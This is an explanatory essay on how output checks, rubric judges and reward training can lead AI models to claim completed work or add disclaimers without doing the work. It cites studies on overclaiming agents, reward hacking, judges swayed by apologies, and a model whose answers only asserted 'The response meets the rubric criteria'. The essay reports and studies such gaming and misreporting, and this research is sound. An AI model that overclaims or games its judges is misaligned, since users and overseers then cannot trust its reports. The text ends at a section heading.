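# Do Output Checks Teach AI Models to Add Disclaimers Instead of Doing the Work?

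## What an output checker sees and how it shapes a model

Developers of language models need to tell good responses from bad ones, both to train the models and to decide which to release. For arithmetic or code, a program can compare the answer with a known result or run the code. A medical explanation, a legal memo or a review of someone's files usually can't be tested this way. The common substitute is an output checker, a person, program or other model that passes or scores a piece of work by reading only its text.

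Output checkers often look for particular statements. A response may have to say that its author reviewed the material, note its own limits, or advise the reader to see a professional. Each statement is supposed to reflect actual work, such as reading the files or giving the derivation. A model that learns to satisfy the checker might learn to do the work and report it, or it might learn only to say that it did. Human organisations often behave similarly when they adopt the visible signs of obeying a rule but change little in practice, which sociologists call symbolic compliance.

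Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a language model that can open files and run commands) to review a folder of forty files, and its final response includes the sentence "I have reviewed all the files." A checker can learn very little from that sentence alone, because an agent that opened only twenty-five files could have written it too. The sentence is evidence of a complete review only to the extent that it appears more often after complete reviews than after partial ones. Estimating that difference requires other information, such as a record of what the agent did.

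In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) give agents sets of files to review, then check the log of each agent's actions to see whether at least one line from every file reached it. They define an overclaim as a final response that reports work the agent's own log shows it did not do. Applying this definition does not require judging the agent's intent or the quality of its review, but it does require the log, so a checker that sees only the final response cannot apply it. Smyth and colleagues also note that agents tend to both do and report the work on easy tasks, but that as a task becomes long or tedious, the work takes more effort while claiming to have done it still takes little.

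### Three kinds of required text

A review claim is a statement that someone read, checked or tested something, such as "I have reviewed all the files." It describes a past event, so it can be plainly false, and it can be checked against a good log.

A limitation notice states what the work leaves out or may have wrong, and it is rarely false. "This analysis may contain errors and does not cover every scenario" is true of nearly any piece of writing, so a reader learns little from it. A specific notice can also be uninformative if it names the wrong gap. The agent that skipped fifteen files might accurately warn that it did not run the test suite, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the tests are the only gap. To catch this, a checker needs the log and some judgement about which gaps matter.

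A disclaimer indicates how far the reader should rely on the text. "Consult a doctor before changing your medication" is sound advice whether the answer above it is careful or careless. It can be true and still change nothing, because the answer stays the same and the reader already knew. Checking logs won't reveal whether a disclaimer has an effect, since there is no event to look up, and neither will counting disclaimers. A checker would have to compare the rest of the answer, or the reader's conduct, with and without the disclaimer. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models (models trained to score responses) harder to fool, has a taxonomy of faults drawn largely from legal answers. The faults include replacing the answer with legal disclaimers and leaving out caveats that belonged there.

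### How a judge turns text into a score

A judge is a language model that serves as an output checker. It usually works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular question. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, print the prompt they gave their judge. It contains the conversation, the numbered criteria with their weights, and an instruction to return true or false for each criterion with no explanation. The prompt includes no log of how the model arrived at its response. The reward is then the sum of the weights of the criteria that the judge marked true, divided by the total positive weight:

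$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge answered true and 0 otherwise.

One of their example questions asks how the pH of water depends on temperature. Under three of its criteria, a response earns 10 points for making clear that pure water has a pH of 7 only at a particular temperature, 9 for mentioning that the splitting of water into ions absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that people should report a pH value with the temperature at which they measured it. If these were the whole rubric, a response that met the first and third criteria but never mentioned heat would score 14/23, or about 0.61.

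Rubrics can also include pitfalls, which have negative weights. If we add an invented pitfall of −5 for claiming that hot pure water is acidic, the same response drops to 9/23, about 0.39, when it includes that mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that awards points for avoiding a pitfall and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. In that version, the response scores 19/28 without the mistake and 14/28 with it. A blank response would score 5/28 because it doesn't contain the mistake.

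For the pH question, writing the response is mostly the same as doing the work, since the task is to explain why the splitting of water absorbs heat. With a criterion such as "the response derives the formula" or "the response verifies the units", a response can announce the step without doing it, and some judges will still mark the criterion as met. Mahmoud and colleagues list among the recurring failures of judges that they treat content a response merely implies as though it were there.

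Rubrics plausibly make this kind of gaming harder, because a list of criteria forces the judge to look for particular content, while a single overall grade hides what earned it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to score with a rubric: the judge can decide each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results, or the judge can consider the whole rubric and return one number. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that breaking the score into parts itself resists gaming. It also reports a proof by Gupta and colleagues that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely misses some true goal. The proof is weaker than it sounds, because the missed goal need not be one that anybody cares about. But people do care whether the agent actually opened the files, and no criterion applied to the text alone can measure that.

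### Eight responses and one reward

A score does nothing to a model until someone uses it. In reinforcement learning the model generates responses, receives a reward for each, and adjusts so that well-rewarded responses become more likely. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of responses. The method compares each reward with the average of the group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

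$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the response's advantage. Training makes responses that score above the group average more likely and those below it less likely (*COPO*, 2025). *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses per question, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, used 16, and Wang and colleagues used 8.

In an invented example, a group of eight agents is asked to review forty files. Two read everything and say they did, two say they did but didn't, and four do neither. A check that looks for the statement in each response gives the first four a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Now suppose that the two agents that did the work also wrote longer responses, because they had findings to report, and that the training set-up subtracts 0.1 for length.

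| Responses | Reward from the text-only check | Advantage | Reward with the length penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with the work and the statement | 1 | +1 | 0.9 | +0.89 |
| 2 with the statement only | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.10 |
| 4 with neither | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces the honest statement and the empty one equally. An agent that read all forty files but did not say so would land in the bottom row, with an advantage of −1. With the penalty, the response that passes with the least work gets the highest reward. GRPO also gives every token (word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage, so the sentence that earned the reward gets no more credit than the analysis around it.

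The later stages of training discourage the work more than the table suggests. Suppose the responses with neither work nor statement have disappeared, and the next group has four responses that do the work and four that skip it but include the statement. With no length penalty, all eight rewards equal 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes this general effect, in which advantages vanish and learning stagnates when the responses in a group are too alike. With the penalty, the reward is 0.9 for doing the work and 1 for skipping it. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 for doing the work and +1 for skipping it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns a reward difference of 0.1 into a push as strong as the one that earlier eliminated the responses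 with neither.

Developers do add length penalties to rewards that come from a judge, partly because judges tend to reward padding. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) applies a penalty that starts above a certain answer length and grows until it reaches a cap, and Wang and colleagues also penalise overlong responses. Since such penalties begin only past a threshold, the example holds only where doing the work pushes a response over it. The penalty's design also matters. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a flat penalty on each reasoning step badly hurt accuracy on hard mathematics problems, probably by suppressing reasoning the model needed, while a penalty aimed at unimportant steps did not. Length penalties also apply to empty boilerplate, and they favour the statement alone because it is only one sentence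 long.

Output checks commonly look at only part of what a model produces. *DeepSeek-R1* scored only the final summary for its helpfulness reward, to interfere with the model's reasoning as little as possible. Its developers had seen models hack learned rewards, so they did not use them for mathematics and coding, and they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

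In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically for models trained on human preferences. Their evaluator sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. Training then favours whatever looks best under that belief, which may differ from what is best. In their simplest example, an AI assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. If the user takes a clean log as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide errors. A user who distrusted clean logs would not reward this. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that looks optimal to the evaluator but isn't must show at least one of two faults. Either it makes the evaluator overestimate its performance (deceptive inflation), or it sacrifices actual performance to make a good impression (overjustification), for instance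 by producing needlessly detailed logs.

Lang and colleagues leave out agents that report their own results directly to the evaluator. A review claim is such a report, so their theorem does not strictly cover it. But an evaluator who has only the agent's report would probably do no better than one who sees half of the log.

### Training on a check and selecting with it

A developer can also use a check without training on it, either by generating many responses and keeping those that pass or by training several models and releasing one that passes. Both are forms of selection, which chooses among existing candidates without changing them.

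Suppose that 20% of candidates do the work and 95% of these pass the check. The others have only learned the right phrases, and 85% of them pass. Out of 100 candidates, 19 pass having done the work and 68 pass without doing it. The share of passing candidates that did the work is 19/87, or about 22%, barely more than the 20% before the check. If only 10% of the others passed, the share would be 19/27, or about 70%. The check's effect depends on the difference between the two pass rates, and it can even lower the share. Suppose the candidates that do the work also admit what they could not finish, and the checker marks them down for it so that only 70% pass, against 85% of the others. The share then falls to about 17%.

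Using a test to select models, unlike training on it, cannot teach the failing ones to pass. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* bases its argument on this difference. In its example, only 10% of the ideas for training a model yield one with the aims its developers intended, and a test passes 90% of those good models and fails 90% of the bad ones. If the developers discard every model that fails and try another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being good. If they instead put the test into the training objective, the chance probably stays near 10%, because the post assumes that every bad model is a small change away from one that passes. As an analogy, the post describes Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks each to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster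 with the sentence and the prize on it, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

The claim about training is an intuition, not a theorem, as the post acknowledges. It assumes that the test is easy to get around, and a check for a required sentence is about as easy to get around as any test could be. In the invented case above, training on the check would push the other candidates' pass rate from 85% towards 100%, closing the small gap that selection relied on.

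Some objections question how clearly selection differs from training. In practice, developers use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next ones, which makes selection somewhat like training. Candidates also resemble one another. If every model from a laboratory claims to have completed reviews it didn't finish, there is no better one to select. A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that training objectives already contain many imperfect stand-ins for what developers want, and that some are better used for training and others kept for measurement. Selection can also feed training directly. *DeepSeek-R1* used rejection sampling, which means generating responses, keeping those that pass a check and training the model further on them. If the check is weak, the model learns to imitate the empty statements that passed.

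### Reward hacking and the other explanations

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the term covers several mechanisms, among them fooling a learned reward, gaming visible tests, tampering with the environment a program runs in, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It advises against pooling them into one rate. One training run can produce both an empty statement that fools the reward by winning credit from a judge and neglect like that of the fifteen unread files.

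Stricter definitions would exclude some cases. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, require that optimising the imperfect measure lead to poor performance on the true one. They call a measure unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and show that, across all possible ways of behaving, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every check is therefore hackable in principle, though a given training run may not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says reward hacking occurs when optimising the measure leaves the true reward lower than it was for the starting model. For example, an agent might read twenty-five files both before and after training, but claim after training to have read forty. Under that definition, this isn't reward hacking if the true reward depends only on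 the reading, but it is if the true reward also falls when the user is misled.

Even a plainly empty statement may not come from reward hacking. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that language models first learn by imitating enormous amounts of human text, and that reward signals only later push them towards responses that seem helpful. Human reports are full of phrases like "after careful review", which a model could pick up without any checker, or copy from another model's responses used as training examples. Imitation and reward can also work together. GRPO can only reinforce a statement that already appears in the group, and Wang and colleagues suggest that copied text may supply the first empty claims, which the judge then rewards.

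Overclaims may also be honest errors, since an agent in a long session might lose track of what it has opened. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaims from ordinary hallucination because the record of the agent's actions is already in its context, the text available to it as it writes. That makes innocent mistakes less likely, but an agent may still fail to use the record. The evidence on intent is mixed. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports many self-serving falsehoods from 16 models run for dozens to hundreds of hours each, but no clear case of an agent writing down an intention to lie and then lying. Halstead and Westover interpret the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini as often showing deliberate deception on certain difficult requests. They also note that when a model does not show its reasoning, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a tendency to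 please the user or deception. This uncertainty matters less for identifying reward hacking, because the definition does not mention intent.

A model may also lack the ability to do the work. If it cannot derive a formula, it may claim to have done so anyway, and a better check would stop the claim without helping the model derive the formula. Smyth and colleagues guarded against one version of this by choosing sets of files small enough to fit within each model's context. They also confirmed that a model could find the defects they had planted when given only the relevant files.

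A model may also claim to have finished work it hasn't because of goal misgeneralization, in which it learns an aim that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it later. If every training task was easy enough to finish, every claim of completion was true and no checker ever rewarded a false one. The model may still have learned to claim completion rather than to complete the work, and the difference would show only when it was given a long task. One could distinguish this from reward hacking by searching the training records for false claims that earned a reward. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends another test for reward hacking generally, which is to close the loophole and see whether the behaviour persists. If a model retrained with a checker that no longer rewards empty statements produces just as many of them, the reward probably did not cause them.

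## Automated judges that credit a statement without checking it

Training can reward an empty statement only if the judge gives credit for the words alone. Researchers can test for this by changing only the statement about a piece of work, so that any change in the score must come from the statement. One group tested safety judges this way by adding stock sentences to finished responses. Another tested a judge of scientific papers by rewriting the authors' descriptions of their papers without changing the papers.

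### Apologies, sources and safety verdicts

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as judges of safety. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Several older models answered the prompts, producing 2,303 pairs of responses. For each pair, the judge had to choose the safer response or declare a tie, without explaining its choice.

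The researchers then altered the responses without removing anything harmful. They added an apologetic refusal at the start, a made-up source, or a closing offer to help with something else, using the same words every time. They also tried a longer rewording with the same meaning, and swapped the order in which the judge saw the two responses.

In a test called tie detection, the researchers paired each response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the altered copy minus the percentage in which it chose the original. Zero means no net preference, and 100 means the judge chose the altered copy every time. In a more realistic test, the researchers paired responses from two different models, altered every response from one model, and measured how many percentage points its share of wins moved.

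| Judge | Apology, tie detection | Made-up source, tie detection | Offer of help, tie detection | Apology, shift in share of wins | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −10 | −14 | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −4 | 0 | 13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | −7 | 2 | 12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −16 | 10 | 10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | −19 | 5 | 6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 2 | −1 | 12 | 66% |
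| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | −4 | −17 | 4 | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | −9 | 2 | 5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | −4 | −8 | 62% |

When two responses contained the same harmful text but one opened with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic one in at least 97% of pairs. Eight other judges also favoured it, by 39 points or more. Command R favoured the response without the apology, and the apology barely affected Command R Plus's choices. Larger models were not reliably less influenced by the apology than smaller ones in the same family.

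The effect shrank when the two responses came from different models, presumably because the judge then had real differences to compare. It was still large enough to matter, since a shift of 15 points would raise a model's win rate from 45% to 60%. Random variation can't explain it, because repeating a run changed no model's win rate by more than one point. The order of the responses mattered even more for some judges, shifting Claude 3 Haiku's results by 29 points.

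An apology misleads a judge because it usually accompanies a refusal. Language models often apologise when they decline a dangerous request, so in ordinary data an apology is a good sign that the response is safe. A judge that relies on this sign will be right until a response apologises and then complies anyway. Comparing the judge with human annotators may not reveal the problem. If most of the safe responses in the comparison set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with people nearly as often as one that recognises danger. Llama 3 70B agreed with people more than any other judge did, yet it strongly favoured apologies. Command R Plus was among the two that agreed least, and it was the steadiest. (Both researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Command R models.)

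But this explanation is incomplete. Offers to help with something else also tend to follow refusals, yet they changed the share of wins by no more than two points for any judge. Made-up sources generally counted against a response, by up to eight points in the comparison between models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had expected the opposite, because safe responses about misinformation often cite sources. They do not settle why it happened. The judges may have been right to penalize made-up sources, since a false source makes a conspiracy theory more persuasive.

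Longer rewordings also had little effect, shifting the share of wins by at most two points. This may be partly because the judges' instructions included a worked example in which a longer version of the same response counted as a tie. The instructions had no such example for apologies.

The researchers also tried majority-vote panels of judges. The best panel combined Command R Plus, chosen for its steadiness, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which agreed well with people and had opposite preferences about order. This panel was much less sensitive to the alterations than single judges and agreed with people 70% of the time, but it remained sensitive to apologies and order. A vote cancels errors only when the members err in different directions. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both favoured apologies, so together they could outvote Command R Plus.

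Judges that rate one response at a time seem harder to sway. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, then counted how often eight judges abandoned a correct verdict. Most of the judges, which included several newer models, rarely did. A disclaimer in front of a harmful response flipped at most 2.8% of correct verdicts. A review claim stating that the model had carefully weighed the possible harm flipped 4.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 3.6% for Llama Guard 4, a model built to filter unsafe content. The researchers treat these smaller effects as suggestive only. The largest effect again came from an opening refusal, which flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

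Disclaimers could also help a judge catch harmful responses. When the researchers added one, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" on ten harmful responses and never changed from "unsafe" to "safe".

Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped, since the opening refusal still flipped its verdict 18.2% of the time. Shorter instructions, which told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and grade only the harmful content, helped far more, cutting the rate to 1.7%. The original instructions had already told it to judge content rather than tone and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-sized models for the judges that followed written instructions, so the strongest models may behave differently.

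That remedy works because the harmful text is in the response. It would not help with a claim to have reviewed a set of files, because the evidence for that claim is outside the response.

### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

Scientific checklists rely heavily on such statements. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, requires authors to attach a checklist to each paper. The 2024 checklist had 15 questions, including whether the proofs are complete, whether the paper reports error bars, and whether it describes the computers used. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification.

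The second question is whether the paper discusses its limitations. According to the guidelines, "no" means that the work has limitations that the paper leaves out, while "not applicable" means that it has none. The organisers evidently worried that authors would leave out weaknesses, since they promise in the guidelines that reviewers will be told not to penalise honesty about them.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a voluntary automated check of these answers, offered to authors before the submission deadline. It used a version of GPT-4 that newer models have long surpassed. For each question, the model received the author's answer and justification, the guidelines, and the text of the paper with its appendices. It could compare the justification with the paper, but it could not see figures or open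 links. It returned written feedback and a score, which authors saw as either "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers never saw the results.

Authors made 234 submissions covering 184 papers. The assistant flagged between 8 and 13 of the 15 questions as needing improvement in every submission, and at least 12 in more than half of them.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether an author could pass the check without improving the paper. They had another model, GPT-4o, revise the authors' justifications in response to the assistant's feedback. After three rounds, GPT-4o picked the highest-scoring version of each justification. The researchers then had the assistant rescore the original and revised justifications three times each for all 234 submissions, which gave 702 scores per question for each version. The rescoring matters because the best of several noisy scores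 will look like an improvement even when nothing has changed. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions even though the papers had not changed.

Some of that increase may have been legitimate, since a clearer justification can point to material that the assistant had overlooked. But the researchers found that GPT-4o had invented details in some revisions, describing hardware that the paper never mentioned and giving a placeholder web address for the code. The assistant gave these justifications full marks. It could not open the address, but it could have checked the hardware description against the paper, which was part of its input. Even a strict judge can therefore accept a false statement that it has the evidence to check. The average scores do not separate invention from honest rewording, so they are not enough to show how often this happened.

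No one trained a model on the judges' verdicts in either the safety experiments or this one, so they don't show that a model learns the habit from such a judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apologies themselves, and GPT-4o revised the justifications because it was instructed to raise the scores.

The authors who used the assistant for its intended purpose reported much better results. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a later summary of the experiment by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, counts 65 separate survey responses after use. In 46 of them the author found the assistant useful, and in 46 the author planned to revise the paper or the checklist. Before using it, 59 of the 65 had expected it to be useful. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

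Of the 35 authors who described specific revisions, 14 planned to give fuller justifications or refer to the relevant parts of the paper, and six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing. Two found they had answered a question wrongly. A few others planned to improve the introduction, the discussion of limitations or the treatment of standard errors.

Resubmission records suggest the same. In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper a second time. They changed at least one justification in 39 cases and at least one answer in 22. Most authors who changed justifications rewrote more than six, and over half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on error bars from "no" to "yes". The assistant's assessment improved for 13% of the rewritten justifications and worsened for 5%. Where authors changed neither the answer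 nor the justification, it improved for 7% and worsened for 12%.

Most of these revisions were probably sincere. Authors had little reason to deceive an assistant whose scores nobody else would see, and a justification that points to the right section is useful to a reviewer. It is less clear how much the papers themselves improved. The comparison covers only the checklists, so a change from "no" to "yes" does not prove that the author added error bars. The study also had no comparison group, and authors often revise in the last days before a deadline anyway. Goldberg and colleagues therefore do not claim that the assistant caused the changes. In its summary, NeurIPS (2024) concluded that such a tool can help authors but should probably not replace human review.

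An honest author could respond to a comment about missing hardware details by adding the real ones, but GPT-4o could use the same comment to invent them. More authors would have had a reason to invent such details if the score had decided whether NeurIPS accepted a paper.

### Removing the authors' answers and running their code

Removing a persuasive justification stops it from influencing the judge. Simeonova's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, did this with 80 papers from NeurIPS 2024. A script deleted the authors' completed checklists, and Gemini 3 Flash filled in new ones from the papers alone. The model's answers matched those of human annotators 85% of the time.

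That figure flatters the model on some questions. On limitations, it agreed with the annotators for 92% of papers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.21. Kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

With $P_o$ at 0.92 and $\kappa$ at 0.21, $P_e$ is about 0.90. The conference had accepted all 80 papers, and nearly all of them discussed limitations, so a model that always answered "yes" would probably have done about as well. The result is therefore weak evidence that Gemini could recognise a paper that left its limitations out, and even weaker evidence that it could tell a serious discussion from an empty one.

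Removing the justifications also left the authors' other statements in place. When asked whether a paper documents the new data or code it introduces, Gemini answered "yes" if the paper contained any link to a repository. It did not have the repository's contents, so a link to an empty page would have passed too. But Gemini was stricter than the annotators about licences for existing data and code. It usually required an explicit licence where they accepted a citation, and its answers matched theirs for only 40% of papers.

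*CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that chooses a suitable reporting checklist for a manuscript and completes it in about 12.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, with 88% accuracy on individual items. But a checklist completed from a manuscript cannot contain evidence that the manuscript lacks. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, make this objection to the NeurIPS assistant, which could check whether a paper claimed to report error bars but not whether they came from real runs. To illustrate this, they print two plausible tables of results, both invented, and invite the reader to pick the real one. They want conferences to require a signed record of each computation, made while it runs and kept out of the authors' control.

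An auditor can also run the code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes such an audit of 36 papers accepted at STAI-X 2026. Authors completed a checklist that named, for each table and figure, the script that produced it and how much of the result others could reproduce. An AI agent then inspected the code and tried to run it, for up to 30 minutes per result. The agent examined 133 tables and figures, and after human review the organisers sent authors 20 requests for clarification or repair, concerning ten papers.

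Nine of those requests concerned a single paper, whose authors acknowledged that several scripts they had listed as available were missing from their submission. They then supplied the scripts and corrected the checklist. Someone who read only the original checklist would have had no reason to doubt it. The organisers eventually closed all 20 requests, though not always after someone had reproduced the result. In six cases, the agent recommended closure after confirming only that the missing code had arrived.

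The authors' statements influenced the audit even with the code available. Dong and colleagues repeated it on the ten papers that had received requests, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent requested action from the authors in 68 of 117 assessments (58.1%) with the completed checklists and in 84 of 117 (71.8%) with the blank ones. Fewer requests could be an improvement, since authors can use a checklist to explain that private data prevent a full reproduction. The experiment had no independent list of real faults, so it cannot show how many of the dropped requests were justified.

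In at least one case the checklist seems to have hidden a fault. The authors had stated that a table should be assembled from saved results. All three audits with the completed checklist followed that instruction and did not rerun the experiments. One audit with a blank checklist traced the numbers to the code that generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one described in the paper.

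A specific statement could also make the audit stricter. For one figure, the authors had named a script that calculated the plotted values. All three audits with the completed checklist found that the script was missing and requested it. An audit with a blank checklist noted the same gap but did not request the script, because the main code for training the model was there.

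## Models trained on rubrics that claim to have met them

The judges in those experiments scored text that already existed. During reinforcement learning, a judge scores thousands of responses and the model changes in response to the scores, so if the judge occasionally scores a bad response too highly, the model can learn to produce more like it. Wang and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, saw this happen while comparing two ways to prepare a small model for training on rubric scores. With one of them, most of the model's responses ended up claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric.

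### Two ways to prepare a model for the same judge

Both methods use a larger model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. In the main experiments, the teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It received the question and the rubric, while the student received only the question.

The first method was supervised fine-tuning, which this section calls imitation. The teacher wrote four responses to each question, and the student learned to reproduce them. The teacher's instructions listed the criteria with their weights. The teacher was told to maximize its total score, but not to mention the rubric, the points or the scoring.

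In the other method, here called feedback (technically, on-policy distillation), the student wrote its own responses. At each token the teacher, with the rubric in view, assigned probabilities to what should come next, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity to reduce at each position was

$$\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$, and the sum covers the teacher's 256 most probable tokens. The sum is large when the student gives little chance to a token that the teacher favours. The student never had to copy a complete response by the teacher.

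Reinforcement learning was the same after either preparation. The student wrote eight responses to each question, Qwen3-32B scored them against the rubric, and a variant of GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The science questions came from a collection described in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which pairs about 110,000 questions from existing datasets with rubrics. Of these questions, 27.1% are scientific. Several AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drafted the criteria while looking at a sample response, and a model merged the drafts. Finally, a model looked at two strong responses and added criteria meant to separate an excellent response from an exceptional one. Li and colleagues intended a program to check objective requirements, such as word counts, and a language model to judge the rest, but the judge in the study by Wang and colleagues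 decided every criterion by reading.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the imitation model's average score from this judge was 0.830 and the feedback model's was 0.894. A search for particular words and phrases flagged 75.2% of the imitation model's responses and 1.7% of the feedback model's for claims of correctness or compliance, or similar language.

### A derivation that was only announced

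One question called for a derivation involving the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each arrangement of a physical system at a given temperature. The feedback model started from the partition function, a sum over all the allowed arrangements:

$$Z = \sum_{\{n_i\}} e^{-\beta \sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i \epsilon_i}$$

In the usual notation, $n_i$ indicates whether position $i$ is occupied, $\epsilon_i$ is the energy of a particle there, and $\beta$ decreases as the temperature rises. The response restricted the sum to arrangements in which neighbouring particles are more than a distance $D$ apart. It then gave the probability of an arrangement with energy $E$ as $e^{-\beta E}/Z$.

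A reader can test formulas like these on a small case, such as three positions with $D$ equal to 1 and every energy set to zero. The allowed arrangements are the empty one, the three with a single particle, and the one with particles at both ends. Each contributes 1 to the sum, so $Z$ is 5 and each arrangement has a probability of one fifth, as it should when all arrangements have the same energy.

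The imitation model's response contains nothing to test. The model wrote that "a specific answer is provided that covers the full required derivation", that the argument is factual and that each section has a clear label. It ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge scored this response 1.000 and the response with the formulas 0.648.

The lower score may have been fair, since a response can contain correct formulas and still miss several criteria, but the perfect score was an error. Wang and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it can't indicate how often such errors occur. A better indication is that at step 600 the judge gave full marks to all eight of the imitation model's responses in 41.2% of the groups. In those groups, as in the earlier invented group of eight agents that all pass, the rubric score could not favour one response over another. Adding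 a real derivation would not have raised the rubric score, and only the length penalty or some other part of the reward could separate the responses.

### Regrading with quoted evidence

To find out how much of the score depended on claims, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged responses again under stricter instructions. It was told not to give credit for a claim alone, and to quote the supporting text for every criterion about content that it marked as met. The researchers then removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

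They regraded the 3,082 of the imitation model's 4,096 responses that the phrase search had flagged. The average score for all 4,096 fell from 0.8297 to 0.4224 when the judge reread the flagged responses, and to 0.4040 after the check on quotations. Since the other responses kept their old scores, the flagged ones must have lost an average of about 0.57 over the two stages.

Nearly all of the fall therefore came from telling the same judge what to ignore. Qwen3-32B could apparently detect that content was missing once its instructions mentioned that this could happen. Its ordinary instructions did not require an explanation and did little to prompt it to check for the passage that a claim referred to.

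The feedback model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the method nearly guaranteed a small change. Only 1.7% of the model's responses were flagged, so the average would have dropped by just 0.017 even if all of them had gone from full marks to zero. The small drop therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the low flag rate, and it doesn't rule out that the model earned credit for other kinds of empty text that the phrase search did not cover.

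There is mild reason to question the small student's score of 0.894. Li and colleagues found that even Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, averaged only about 0.6 on their rubrics. But training on rubrics is supposed to raise scores, and the two studies used different judges and mixes of questions, so the student's score may be genuine. It would be easier to trust if the researchers had regraded a random sample of the responses that the search did not flag.

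Grading a sample of honest responses under both sets of instructions would also have helped explain the fall in the imitation model's score. The stricter instructions told the judge to disregard claims of having met the criteria and to provide a quotation for each criterion. Requiring quotations might lower an honest response's score too, for instance when the support is spread over several paragraphs. Without that sample, we can't tell how much of the 0.43 fall came from discounting empty claims and how much from harsher grading in general. The grading would have to be extremely harsh to account for most of the fall.

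### Which model the figures describe

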